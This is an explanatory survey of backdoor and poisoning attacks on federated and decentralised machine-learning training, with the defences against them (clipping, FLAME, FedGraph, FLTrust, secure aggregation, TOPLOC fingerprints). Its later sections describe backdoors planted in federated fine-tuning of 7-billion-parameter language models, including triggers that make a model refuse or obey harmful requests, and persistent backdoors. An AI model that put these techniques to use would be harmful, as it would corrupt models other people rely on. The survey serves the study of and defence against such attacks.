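In tests with 100 participants on CIFAR10 and about 83,000 on a word-prediction task, a single attacker chosen for one round immediately raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100% without reducing accuracy on the normal task. With repeated attacks on word prediction, controlling 8 of 80,000 participants was enough for an average success rate of 50%. Attackers who only mislabelled their data would need 400 participants for the same result according to the paper's introduction, but 2.5% of participants, or 2,000, according to its results section. On CIFAR10, the attack worked as well with 1% of participants as mislabelling alone did with 20%.

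### Size limits and noise

Scaling makes the attacker's update unusually long, so one defence is for the server to shorten any update longer than a limit M to length M. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) tested this defence, called norm clipping, on handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 participants per round. The attacker wanted the model to read certain people's 7s as 1s. Unlike in most of the 2018 tests, honest participants could hold correctly labelled examples of the same 7s.

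One attacker took part in every round and knew the limit on update length. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2. A limit of 3 stopped the attack and hardly affected normal accuracy. With 30 equally weighted participants, the attacker could then move the model by at most 3/30 = 0.1 per round. A limit of 5 was too loose on its own, but adding a little random noise to the model made up for much of the difference. The attack also became less effective when attackers made up less than 1% of participants.

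Sun and colleagues warned that attackers might find more effective updates within the limit, and gave no general method for choosing the limit or the amount of noise. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had been less optimistic about the same defences. In their word-prediction tests, some backdoors survived when attackers made up 5% of a round's participants, and settings strict enough to stop these backdoors also reduced normal accuracy.

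How well clipping and noise stop a backdoor seems to depend heavily on the task. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) reports that clipping reduced a CIFAR10 backdoor's success from 90% to 26%, and clipping with noise reduced it to 16%. Three word-prediction backdoors still worked 60% to 70% of the time after clipping, and adding noise lowered this only slightly.

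### Backdoors on rare inputs

Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) responded to Sun and colleagues in *Attack of the Tails* with edge-case backdoors, which affect inputs that hardly anyone else has. For example, they trained a CIFAR10 classifier to label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. CIFAR10 contains no pictures of those planes, so the honest participants' training did little to correct the error.

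The attacker can get past clipping by training on a mixture of normal and mislabelled pictures and regularly pulling the model back to within a fixed distance of the shared one, so that the final update is short enough to pass. With carefully chosen limits, this attack got past clipping, weak noise, Krum, Multi-Krum and the geometric median. Krum helped the attacker when it selected the false update. A simpler version, in which the attacker only changed its training data, usually failed against Krum.

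Attackers making up 0.5% to 1% of participants were enough to plant these backdoors. The attack became weaker when honest participants held some of the rare pictures with correct labels, but it was still fairly strong when they held half of those pictures. Wang and colleagues don't claim that it beats every defence. Their results are compatible with those of Sun and colleagues, because clipping works better when honest participants have examples that contradict the backdoor.

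Stricter defences can harm people whose data is unusual. When Wang and colleagues gave ten honest participants correctly labelled pictures of Southwest planes, Krum selected none of their updates. Adding enough noise removed the backdoor, but it reduced accuracy on Southwest planes more than on other pictures.

### How hard is detection?

Wang and colleagues also argue that backdoors are hard to prevent and detect in general. Their first theorem concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a model. If a model has such examples, a small change to one layer's weights can make it produce the same errors on the unaltered inputs. Preventing backdoors would then be at least as hard as preventing adversarial examples, which nobody knows how to do. But the proof requires the layer to have at least as many neurons as there are examples whose outputs must be preserved or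 changed. Few networks meet that condition for a full training set.

Checking whether a network gives the right output on every possible input is NP-hard, a result close to the one by Jagielski and colleagues on comparing two networks. The NP-hardness of this check doesn't show that the backdoors attackers actually plant are hard to find.

The third result explains why searching for a backdoor can fail. It relies on a network like those that resist extraction, which output zero on almost every input. For example, a network that takes 100 numbers between 0 and 1 might give a nonzero output only when their average exceeds 0.9. The output is flat everywhere else, so a search has no slope to follow towards the backdoor. A defender who can guess the trigger doesn't need that slope.

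### FLAME

*FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) combines several defences so that each can be milder. The method, also called FLAME, works as follows in each round.

1. The server measures the angles between the submitted models and looks for a cluster containing more than half of them. It discards the rest.
2. It takes the median length of all the updates as the limit and shortens any remaining update that exceeds it. If the lengths are 1, 2, 2, 3 and 20, the limit is 2.
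3. It averages the remaining models and adds random noise in proportion to the limit.

The first two steps, filtering and clipping, reduce the noise needed. In a test on network traffic with 40 attackers among 100 participants, noise alone removed the backdoor completely only at a level that reduced accuracy to 54.2%. With both steps applied first, a tenth of that noise was enough, and accuracy stayed at 100%.

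The table gives further results in percent, before and after adding FLAME.

| Attack | Task | Backdoor success | Normal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model replacement, trained to look normal | Word prediction | 100 → 0 | 22.6 → 22.3 |
| Model replacement, trained to look normal | Photographs | 81.9 → 0 | 89.8 → 91.9 |
| Rare inputs | Photographs | 42.8 → 4.0 | 84.3 → 79.3 |
| Size-limited updates | Photographs | 56.1 → 0.5 | 68.8 → 65.1 |

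Nguyen and colleagues state that accuracy fell by less than 0.4% in all experiments, but they report losses of 5.0 and 3.7 percentage points in the last two rows. FLAME still did much better than some of the general aggregation rules. Against model replacement on the photographs, Krum left the backdoor working every time, and the median removed it but reduced accuracy to 50.1%.

FLAME needs an honest majority in every round, and its proof covers only linear models. *FTA* (2023) reports that an attack with triggers that vary from input to input defeated both clipping and FLAME.

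### After the attacker leaves

A backdoor fades if honest updates change the parameters that produce it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that backdoors planted in the first rounds disappeared quickly, because honest updates were still large and pointed in similar directions. Those planted near convergence lasted much longer. Backdoors also lasted longer when their trigger sentences were rare. In the word-prediction model, 94% of the parameters represented individual words, and participants changed only those for words in their own data, so honest updates seldom changed the parameters for rare words.

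More recent attacks are designed to last. In *SPA* (2025), three attackers took part during a window of 100 rounds, and the backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time over 900 rounds later. The server used no defence in this test, and most older attacks faded quickly under the same conditions. SPA makes the model represent trigger inputs much like normal examples of the target class, so honest training doesn't counteract the backdoor.

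Attacking less often can also make a backdoor more durable. *STAIN-FL* (2026) reports that the backdoor success rate took 53 rounds to settle below 25% after continuous attacks, but 250 rounds after sparse, gradual ones. In one case, the rate hadn't settled below 20% after 919 rounds.

A robust aggregation rule can meet its convergence guarantee while the model contains a working backdoor, because the guarantee concerns the average loss over the honest participants' data. If the trigger appears in one of every 100,000 examples and the backdoor raises the loss on those examples from 0.1 to 10, the average loss rises by only about 0.0001. If no honest participant has an example with the trigger, the average loss doesn't rise at all.

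### Federated language models

Participants who fine-tune a language model together usually leave its original weights unchanged and train small added matrices, a method called LoRA. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the added matrices can contain about 17 million parameters. In *FedGraph*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested backdoors in this setting over 20 rounds with ten participants, up to four of them malicious. One type of backdoor made the model express negative opinions when its input contained a trigger, and another made it refuse to answer.

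The table shows how often the trigger worked, in percent. Each range covers five ways of building the backdoor.

| Model | Behaviour | Plain averaging | FLAME | FedGraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | Negative opinions | 44–92 | 49–88 | 0 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | Refusal | 40–91 | 39–89 | 0–18 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | Negative opinions | 18–52 | 17–48 | 0–1 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | Negative opinions | 7–38 | 2–31 | 0–4 |

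FLAME hardly helped on Llama or Qwen. Chen and colleagues explain that honest updates to a language model vary widely, while attackers with a shared goal send similar ones. Their defence, FedGraph, links participants whose updates point in nearly the same direction and uses the pattern of links to decide whom to exclude. Attackers who know this might avoid detection by making their updates less alike. According to the abstract, attack success rates under FedGraph are below 10%, but some in the full results are higher, including the 18% in the table.

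Chen and colleagues also tried to make the models obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. With plain averaging, Llama obeyed 43% to 57% of such requests with the trigger and 40% to 47% without it. The attack had weakened the model's safety training in general, which an ordinary safety test would reveal.

A model can acquire a backdoor even if every participant is honest. Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, assumed that participants had unknowingly collected poisoned examples from public sources. When 10% of the training data was poisoned and spread across all ten participants, the backdoor worked 93% to nearly 100% of the time. When only some participants had poisoned examples, in the same proportion of their data, the success rate was below 1% with one affected participant and above 60%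 with four.

Krum and a filter called FreqFed kept the attack's success near zero as long as fewer than half of the participants were affected. But FreqFed mostly failed in Chen and colleagues' tests, possibly because the participants in those tests had less similar data and the attackers scaled up the false updates. Neither defence works when most participants hold poisoned examples. *ProtegoFed* (2026) instead looks for poisoned examples in the participants' data. The server may also be the attacker, as in *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026), where defences that the server runs offer no protection.

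In both sets of experiments on 7-billion-parameter models, the poisoned data was present throughout training, so the success rates don't measure whether the backdoor lasts after poisoning stops. *BackFed* (2025) provides some evidence from two small language models. It tested model replacement with attackers controlling 10% of participants for 200 rounds, and the backdoors still worked more than 95% of the time 200 rounds after the attack ended. For large models, *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) describes a related attack outside federated learning. The attacker chooses a trigger so that learning the backdoor changes the model in similar ways to learning the normal task. Later training on clean data then tends to reinforce the backdoor.

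## How exposed are federated systems in use?

Systems that train across millions of phones are hard to corrupt as long as fake devices can't join. An attacker would need thousands of real phones, and a simple limit on the size of each update would prevent most of the damage. A consortium of ten hospitals or banks has less protection, because one malicious member makes up 10% of the participants. Many systems also hide individual updates from the server to protect privacy, so the server can't use most rules for robust aggregation.

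### Documented systems

*Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) reports that Google, Apple and Meta use federated learning in their products, across millions of devices. In *Private Federated Learning In Real World Application* (2025), Ji, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues at Apple describe an app selection model trained on users' own devices.

Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024) reports that Google used differential privacy to train more than 30 language models for Gboard, its Android keyboard, and requires it for future models trained on user data. Under differential privacy, adding or removing one user's data changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a tiny failure probability δ. Google Research calls the guarantee strong at an ε of 1 and reasonable at an ε of 10. The ε values for Gboard's models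 ranged from 0.994, a factor of 2.7, to 13.69, a factor of about 880,000.

Google has since described three systems that use trusted hardware to hide user data from the company. They find new words that people type in Gboard (March 2025), analyse how people use AI features (October 2025), and collect statistics for SafetyCore, an Android system that warns users about unwanted content (May 2026). All three analyse data rather than train models.

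These measures mainly protect users' data and do less to protect the model from dishonest users. Differential privacy limits how much one user can influence the model, but the limit weakens quickly as more users collude. With an ε of 1, ten colluding users can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

The documented federated systems among companies are older. *MPAF* (Cao and Gong, 2022) mentions MELLODDY, a drug discovery project run by pharmaceutical companies, and WeBank, a Chinese bank that used federated learning to predict credit risk.

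### How many devices would an attacker need?

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argues that most research on Byzantine attacks assumes implausibly powerful attackers. Researchers commonly assume that attackers control 20% or more of the participants. Gboard had about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of them would control 250 million devices.

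The researchers consider 0.1% a realistic upper limit for attackers who only corrupt the data on a device, and 0.01% for those who send false updates, which requires breaking into the device's software. For a system of ten million devices, at their price of about $25 for a cheap phone, these shares mean:

| Share of devices | Number of devices | Cost of buying them |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000,000 | $50 million |
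| 0.1% | 10,000 | $250,000 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | $25,000 |

Besides buying the phones, the attacker has to get past their security, avoid detection, and pay engineers to keep up with changes to the app. Someone who hijacked other people's phones instead would face similar problems, and could make money more directly by stealing bank logins. An insider at the app's developer might reach a large share of the devices, but could probably take over the server as well.

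The realistic shares of compromised devices come from surveys and discussions among experts, not from measurements of actual attacks. Two of the four researchers also worked at Google, which operates federated systems. Even so, a 20% share looks very unlikely on real phones, given the arithmetic. A government or a large competitor could afford a share of 0.1%.

### Tests at realistic shares

Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated attacks on three tasks, with 25 to 50 participants per round. The table gives accuracy in percent under plain averaging.

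| Task | Participants | No attack | Corrupted data, 0.1% | False updates, 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 34,000 | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR10 photographs | 1,000 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Shopping records | 5,000 | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

The figures for handwritten characters are uncertain. The table uses those from the paper's introduction, but the paper's results section gives losses of about 5 points for corrupted data and 2 points for false updates.

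Plain averaging did this well mostly because the server rarely picked an attacker. With 50 participants per round and attackers making up 0.01% of all participants, only about one round in 200 includes an attacker. But Shejwalkar and colleagues note that real systems may use up to 5,000 participants per round. At that size, about two rounds in five would include an attacker, and a single huge update is enough to wreck the average.

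They also recorded the highest accuracy the model reached during training. This is a fair measure if the server tests every version and keeps the best one. Cao and Gong point out that otherwise, an attacker selected near the end of training could ruin a model that had scored well earlier.

The evidence for simple defences is stronger. With norm clipping, Multi-Krum or a trimmed mean, attacks by a realistic share of participants reduced accuracy by at most one percentage point, and most reduced it by less than a point even when 1% of participants were attackers. In a 5,000-round test where 0.1% of participants sent false updates, accuracy did not fall with Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, and fell by less than 5% with norm clipping.

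Norm clipping requires hardly more computation than averaging. When nobody attacked, norm clipping and the trimmed mean both reached the same 86.6% accuracy on CIFAR10 as averaging, while the median reached 84.2%, Bulyan 81.1% and Krum only 46.9%. Limiting how many examples each device may contribute was enough to defend against corrupted data.

These results concern attacks that lower overall accuracy. They don't cover backdoors on rare inputs, some of which have got past clipping.

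### Fake clients

Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the operator keeps fake accounts out, but Cao and Gong reject this assumption. Their attacker uses free Android emulators to run many simulated phones on ordinary computers instead of hijacking real ones.

A simulated phone has no real user data, so the attacker can't estimate what honest updates look like. MPAF, the attack that Cao and Gong designed, needs only the current model, which the server sends to every selected participant. The attacker generates a useless model with random parameters, and every fake client then sends

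update = λ × (useless model − current model)

where λ is a large number, set to a million in most tests. If a parameter is 5.0 in the current model and 0.3 in the useless one, each fake client sends −4.7 million.

A trimmed mean discards these extreme values, but it also discards the same number of honest values from the other end. This shifts the result slightly towards the useless model, and the shifts add up over the rounds because the target never changes. Two simpler attacks, sending random noise and reversing the model's last step, pushed in different directions from round to round and did little harm.

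The tests used 1,000 honest participants. Ten fake clients reduced a model trained with plain averaging to random guessing. On the shopping records, MPAF with 100 fake clients lowered accuracy under the trimmed mean by 32 percentage points, even though the server was given the exact number of fakes. The simpler attacks lowered it by at most 4 points. With 250 fake clients, MPAF lowered it by 49 points.

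Adding norm clipping to the trimmed mean didn't solve the problem. On pictures of clothes, accuracy was 85% without an attack or clipping, and 68% under attack with the best clipping limit. Stricter limits blocked more of the attack but also shortened the honest updates, so the model learned less.

The two papers differ mainly on how many participants an attacker can control. In a system of ten million phones, an attacker would need a million simulated devices to add fakes equal to 10% of the honest participants. Cao and Gong show that emulators are cheap, but they did not test whether a real service would accept simulated devices. Google can ask an Android phone for evidence that it is genuine, and Shejwalkar and colleagues say that an operator facing millions of fake accounts should fix these checks before using federated learning.

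A later study, *Fake or Compromised?* (2024), calls fake clients a realistic threat. It places MPAF at the simple end of a range of attacks that differ in cost and impact.

### One bad member in ten

Hospitals and banks know who their partners are, so fake clients are much less of a concern. Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated 50 organisations whose customers or patients supplied corrupted data, and found no effect even under plain averaging. They didn't test organisations that send false updates, which they considered impractical because the members sign contracts, maintain their software professionally and risk prosecution. An outside hacker would also have to stay inside a member's systems for a long time.

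Such an attack is therefore unlikely, but the attacker's share would be large if it happened. In a consortium of ten, one bad member is 10% of the participants and two are 20%, shares that seem implausible in a federation of phones. The attacker may not need long, since Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted a backdoor in a single round. Contracts also don't prevent software faults, which can produce false updates without any attacker.

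### Trusting a small dataset

An operator that can't be sure most participants are honest can rely on trusted data instead, as Xiao and colleagues do. FLTrust, an earlier method of this kind by Cao, Fang and colleagues (2021), uses a small clean dataset (about 100 examples in the main tests) that the server's operator collects.

1. The server trains on its own examples and computes its own update.
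2. It gives each participant's update a weight equal to the cosine of the angle between that update and its own. If the angle is 90 degrees or more, the weight is zero.
3. It rescales every update to the length of its own and takes the weighted average.

Suppose the server's update for two parameters is (1, 0). An attacker who sends (−100, 0) gets a weight of zero. Two honest participants send (2, 0) and (3, 4), which the server rescales to (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and weights by 1 and 0.6. The weighted average is (0.85, 0.3), and it would stay the same if a thousand more attackers sent (−100, 0).

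Gaps in a trusted dataset can hurt honest participants. Someone who writes in a language the dataset lacks might send (0, 2), which also gets a weight of zero. The server also has to see every update to measure its angle.

### When the server can't see the updates

*Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) describes how Google combined federated learning with secure aggregation, which reveals only the sum of the updates. In the usual version, each pair of phones agrees on a random number that one phone adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own.

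Suppose phones A, B and C have the values 1.0, 1.2 and 0.4. A and B agree on 7, A and C on −3, and B and C on 5. The server receives:

- A: 1.0 + 7 − 3 = 5.0
- B: 1.2 − 7 + 5 = −0.8
- C: 0.4 + 3 − 5 = −1.6

The random numbers cancel in the sum, which is the correct 2.6, but no single message reveals a phone's value.

The server can't calculate a median, a trimmed mean or Krum from a sum of updates, and it can't clip (shorten) an individual update that is too long. Each phone therefore has to clip its own update, and an attacker who controls the phone can skip that step.

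Some systems compromise by revealing a little more. *GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) describes SHARE, which adds up the updates in random groups and applies a robust rule to the groups' means. As with bucketing, one attacker can spoil a whole group. BREA shows the server the distances between updates, which Multi-Krum needs, but those distances also contain information about the participants' data.

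### Proofs about hidden updates

RoFL (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) and ACORN (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2022) use zero-knowledge proofs to let a participant show that its update is within a length limit without revealing the update. The proof is a short piece of data that the participant could hardly have produced if the update were too long, and the server rejects any update without a valid one.

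Bell and colleagues report that the proofs add about a tenth to the amount of data each participant sends. A participant needs up to 80 seconds of computing for 250,000 numbers. At that rate, a model with a million parameters would take more than five minutes.

Such proofs enforce norm clipping, which worked well as a defence when attackers were few. They don't stop attacks that stay within the norm limit, so they protect a small consortium much less.

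### Trusted hardware

*Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) describes Google's approach, which includes trusted execution environments. These are protected areas of a processor that keep a program's data hidden even from the machine's owner and can prove to outsiders which program is running. Participants encrypt their updates so that only that program can read them.

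Inside the protected area, the updates are ordinary numbers, so the program could run any robust rule with little extra computation. But participants have to trust the hardware's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from such processors. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) reports that the SafetyCore system combines the hardware with a new secure aggregation protocol.

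### A median of hidden values

Touat and colleagues designed Giskard, a protocol that uses yes-or-no questions to calculate an approximate median without a central server or special hardware.

Suppose five honest participants have the values 0.4, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.5, two attackers always answer yes, and all values must lie between −2 and 2. The protocol first asks whether each participant's value is at most 0. Only the two attackers say yes, which is short of the required majority of four, so the median must be above 0. The protocol next asks whether each value is at most 1. Four participants say yes, so the median is at most 1. The protocol keeps halving the interval and ends close to 1.0, the ordinary median. An attacker can't send −10, because participants only answer yes or no, and each answer changes the count by at most one.

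To keep the answers secret, each participant splits its answer into pieces and sends them to a small, randomly chosen committee. The committee checks that each hidden answer is a yes or a no, adds up the answers and passes the hidden total to a higher committee. The top committee adds random noise for privacy and reveals only the noisy count. The protocol works only if fewer than a quarter of the participants are Byzantine, so it would need at least nine participants to handle the two attackers in the example.

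Touat and colleagues calculated how much data the busiest participant might have to send and receive to compute the median of a single number when 10% of participants are Byzantine. They found 392 gigabytes with 1,000 participants and 1.99 terabytes with a million. The amount grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so even the 80,000-parameter classifier from *A Little Is Enough* would need about 31 petabytes per round with 1,000 participants.

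Giskard uses up to 722 times less communication per participant than a similar protocol in which one committee does all the work. It is a large improvement on earlier serverless methods but is still far from usable for training a neural network.

### Privacy noise helps attackers hide

Participants who don't trust the server at all can add random noise to their updates before sending them. The noise makes honest updates vary more, so false ones are harder to detect.

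Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, proved that this conflict is unavoidable when the server may be curious about the data. Under certain conditions, any method that provides both differential privacy and robustness must allow an error of at least about

d/(ε²nm²) + (f/n) × 1/(ε²m²) + (f/n) × G²

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Here d is the number of parameters, m is the number of examples each participant holds, and G² measures how much the honest participants' data differs. The first term is the cost of privacy alone and the third is the cost of robustness alone. The second is an extra cost that arises only when a system needs both. Halving ε, which makes the privacy guarantee stricter, quadruples the first two terms, while doubling each participant's data divides them by four.

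For large models, the extra error can be small. The second term is f/d times the first, so with ten attackers and a million parameters it is a hundred-thousandth as large. Reaching this minimum requires a suitable aggregation rule. For the coordinate-wise and geometric medians, Allouah and colleagues could guarantee only a bound on the extra error that is d times higher. With ten attackers, that bound is ten times the error from privacy alone. Their own rule, SMEA, avoids this factor, but it must compare every possible group of n − f participants, which is impractical in all but small systems.

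The conflict between privacy and robustness disappears if participants can trust whoever combines their updates. The server then adds noise once, after combining the updates, and Allouah and colleagues cite work showing that in this setting the two properties reinforce each other. Trusted hardware and Giskard are both meant to allow this without a trusted operator.

Touat and colleagues compared the two ways of adding noise in a simulation with 11,850 participants, 24% of them Byzantine, on handwritten characters. When the attackers reversed their updates and ε was 10, Giskard's method reached about 91% accuracy, roughly 56 percentage points more than either method that added noise to each update. Under inner-product manipulation, a stronger attack, it reached 63.1% with an ε of 100, compared with 16.0% for the better of the other two. Even the best method in this test therefore lost much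 of its accuracy under the stronger attack, at an ε that guarantees practically no privacy.

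## How are training runs open to strangers protected?

Organisers of open training runs mostly check participants' work and expel those who cheat. They can check the work because the training data is usually public. These checks catch crude cheating with modest overhead, but they can miss a participant who submits genuine work chosen to teach the model something harmful. They also don't stop anyone from keeping a copy of the weights. In one design, no participant ever holds a complete, working set of weights, but its developers have tested it only in simulation on a single machine.

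### Training with strangers

Developers of the largest language models use tens of thousands of processors in one place, which few organisations can afford. In decentralised training, independent contributors pool their machines over the internet. Volunteers have long donated computing time to scientific projects such as Folding@home, but training a leading language model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. In *Unextractable Protocol Models*, Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026) argue that such collaborations can't work on a large scale unless contributors are paid.

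Reinforcement learning suits training runs open to strangers because most of the computation goes into writing answers to practice problems. A contributor downloads the current model, has it answer some problems and sends back the text. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 32 billion parameters this way. The contributors' machines did about 4.5 times as much computation as the trusted machines that updated the model.

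An open training run lacks many of the protections of a phone network or a group of hospitals. Anyone can register under many names without signing a contract. Payment attracts freeloaders, who don't want to harm the model but want the reward without doing the work. A model too large for one machine also has to be split by layers, so participants depend on each other's intermediate results.

Open training runs have one advantage over federated learning when the data is public, because anyone can repeat a participant's calculation and compare the results.

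### Random recomputation

Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2021), in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, use this advantage in a method that needs no trusted server.

1. A public random seed determines which examples each participant uses, so everyone knows what it should calculate.
2. Each participant publishes a hash of its gradient, which prevents it from changing the gradient later.
3. The participants combine their gradients with centred clipping, which limits the damage a false one can do.
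4. They then jointly draw random numbers that nobody can predict or control. These numbers select some participants as validators, and each validator recomputes another participant's gradient.
5. If a validator reports a mismatch, everyone repeats the calculation. They ban the cheat or, if the accusation was false, the accuser.

In a test on CIFAR10 photographs, seven of 16 participants were Byzantine. With two validators per step, which took up an eighth of the computing power, the model quickly regained its accuracy after every attack tested. One validator was enough except against the attack from *A Little Is Enough*. The participants had usually banned all the attackers within 150 steps. Two validators check each attacker about once in eight steps, and nine of the 16 potential validators are honest, so by a rough calculation an attacker has about a 7% chance of being caught at each step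 and less than a 3% chance of lasting 50 steps.

Gorbunov and colleagues propose dealing with Sybil identities by requiring newcomers to calculate correct gradients for some time before their work counts. An attacker with 100 identities then has to do the work of 100 participants, so the attacker's influence depends on computing power rather than the number of identities. Giskard, the serverless median designed by Touat and colleagues, instead assumes a fixed list of authenticated participants.

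Random recomputation in this form requires every participant to hold the whole model.

### A fingerprint for each answer

Exact comparison is difficult for language models because graphics processors round differently depending on the hardware and the order of operations. Small differences can grow over a long answer. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a fingerprint that tolerates them.

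Every 32 tokens, the worker takes the hidden vector from which the last layer computes the logits and keeps its 128 largest entries. Rounding errors mostly affect small entries, so the large ones come out nearly the same on any machine. The worker then finds a polynomial that passes through these entries and sends its coefficients.

Suppose the worker keeps only two entries, a 9 in position 1 and a 5 in position 3. The line y = 11 − 2x passes through both points, so the worker sends just 11 and −2. A validator runs the stated model on the same text, finds its own two largest entries and checks whether they lie on the line. Another model might have its largest entries in positions 2 and 6, with values 8 and 6, but the line gives 7 and −1 there, so the check would fail.

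The fingerprint takes up 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, compared with about 262,000 bytes for the full vectors of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Making it takes 0.26 milliseconds per token, compared with 986 seconds for zkLLM, an earlier cryptographic method. The validator can process the finished answer all at once instead of token by token, which makes checking an answer up to 100 times faster than generating it, according to Jaghouar and colleagues.

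Ong and colleagues set the limit at 38 mismatches among the 128 entries, with further limits on smaller differences. The same model run on different hardware and software produced at most 28 mismatches. A different model produced at least 125, and a hidden change to the prompt produced at least 67. The method therefore made no errors in these tests. But the researchers chose the limits after analysing some of the same measurements, so the real error rate may be higher.

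The fingerprint may miss slight retraining or small changes to the prompt. It also can't detect a worker who generates the answer with a model that needs less compute and then runs the correct model over the finished text to get a valid fingerprint.

### Checks and penalties in INTELLECT-2

INTELLECT-2 combined TOPLOC with other checks, each aimed at a particular way of cheating.

| Way to cheat | Check |
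|---|---|
| Use a different model | TOPLOC fingerprint |
| Write with a cheap model and fingerprint with the right one | The right model must not give very low probabilities to many of the chosen tokens |
| Stop early to save computation | The answer must reach the maximum length or end with a stop token whose probability was above 0.1 |
| Pick easy problems | The worker's address and the training step determine the problems |

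Making the fingerprints slowed the workers by about 1%. The validators checked a random sample of the answers, usually within a minute. If a file failed the check, the system expelled the worker and "slashed" it, which in such networks usually means taking some of a deposit.

A deposit makes random checks more effective. If cheating saves a worker $1 per file and validators check one file in ten, a penalty above $10 makes cheating unprofitable on average. Deposits also make holding many identities more expensive, but they exclude honest contributors who can't afford one.

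In the INTELLECT-2 training run, strangers could contribute only by generating answers. Prime Intellect controlled the validators, the weight-distribution servers, and the machines that updated the model, so no outsider could send a false gradient.

### Evaluators who may lie

A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, but the quality of a summary is harder to check. In a scheme called proof of quality, a network pays several participants to score each answer from 0 to 10. *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when some of these evaluators are dishonest. The paper's network answers customers' queries rather than training a model, but training runs that depend on scores face the same problem.

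Tian and colleagues simulated four kinds of false scoring and found that robust rules for combining scores, such as the median, tracked a reference measure of quality more closely than the mean did.

They also give each evaluator a trust weight w, which changes after every score:

new w = w × (1 + λ(0.5 − d))

Here d is the evaluator's distance from the combined score, divided by 10, and λ is the learning rate. This rule is lenient. If λ is 0.1 and the combined score is 8, an evaluator who gives 4 still gains 1% in weight, while one who gives 8 gains 5%. Weights are capped, so the two evaluators count equally once both reach the cap.

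The network also pays evaluators for agreeing with each other, which doesn't ensure that their scores are accurate. Tian and colleagues found that even honest evaluators varied greatly, and that on some tasks, certain evaluators tended to give lower scores to better answers.

### Harmful answers that earn full marks

An answer can be correct and still teach the model something harmful. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, demonstrated this on GRPO, a widely used method of reinforcement learning. GRPO collects several answers to each problem, rewards the correct ones, and compares each reward with the group's average:

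advantage = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation

If two of four answers are correct, the correct ones get an advantage of 1 and the others get −1. Training then makes every token in the correct answers more likely, whether or not that token helped. If a correct answer contains an irrelevant phrase, the model learns the phrase along with the arithmetic.

The researchers tested two defences while training models with 1.5 billion parameters, with attackers making up a quarter of the participants. One defence rejects answers containing any token outside the model's 50 most likely choices at that point, and the other uses a separate 14-billion-parameter model to judge each answer.

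| What the attackers taught | Effect on honest participants' models | Token check | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a set phrase | In almost 100% of answers within 40 rounds | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| Calculate 2 + 2 = 5 | In about 90% of answers | Failed | Worked only after about 50 rounds |
| Import the attacker's code library | In over 50% of answers | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| Write needlessly long answers | Length more than doubled | Failed | Failed |

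Attackers didn't need to know the correct answers, since they could ask the model many times and use its most common answer. A small share of attackers was more effective when participants chose their own problems, because the attackers then supplied every answer to the problems they chose.

In the last attack, the attackers had the model answer each question 80 times and submitted the longest of the best-scoring answers. The model did write that answer, so a fingerprint like TOPLOC's wouldn't detect the manipulation. A public seed for the random choices in each answer would prevent this selection, but only if every machine could reproduce the calculation exactly. Limiting the length of answers would also reduce the damage.

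The judge rejected about a quarter of good, honest solutions, which wastes contributors' work. Blagoev and colleagues didn't test attackers who write instructions to the judge into their answers. As of November 2025, they knew of no active system that paid participants for this kind of training, so the results come from experiments rather than attacks on real systems.

### Runs split by layers

When a model is split by layers, each participant runs a few consecutive layers, called a stage. The participant sends its results, called activations, to the next stage and later sends gradients back to the previous one. A participant can corrupt either. Robust aggregation rules can't prevent this, because the false values reach other participants before anyone combines updates. An honest participant who receives corrupted activations will also produce strange results and may be blamed for them.

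*SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) places a trusted verifier between each pair of stages. The verifier keeps a running average of past activations and gradients and flags a participant whose values deviate unusually far from it. It bans a participant immediately for an extreme deviation or after five milder violations, though 100 clean steps remove a violation from the record. When a verifier finds a corrupted batch, it notifies later verifiers so that they don't flag the participants who receive it.

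The method uses much less computation than having two participants do every calculation. In tests with up to 176 participants and models with up to 4 billion parameters, its F1 scores, which fall with both missed attackers and false alarms, were above 90%. For example, catching 18 of 20 attackers and wrongly flagging two honest participants gives a score of 90%. Weak attacks went undetected more often but did less harm to training.

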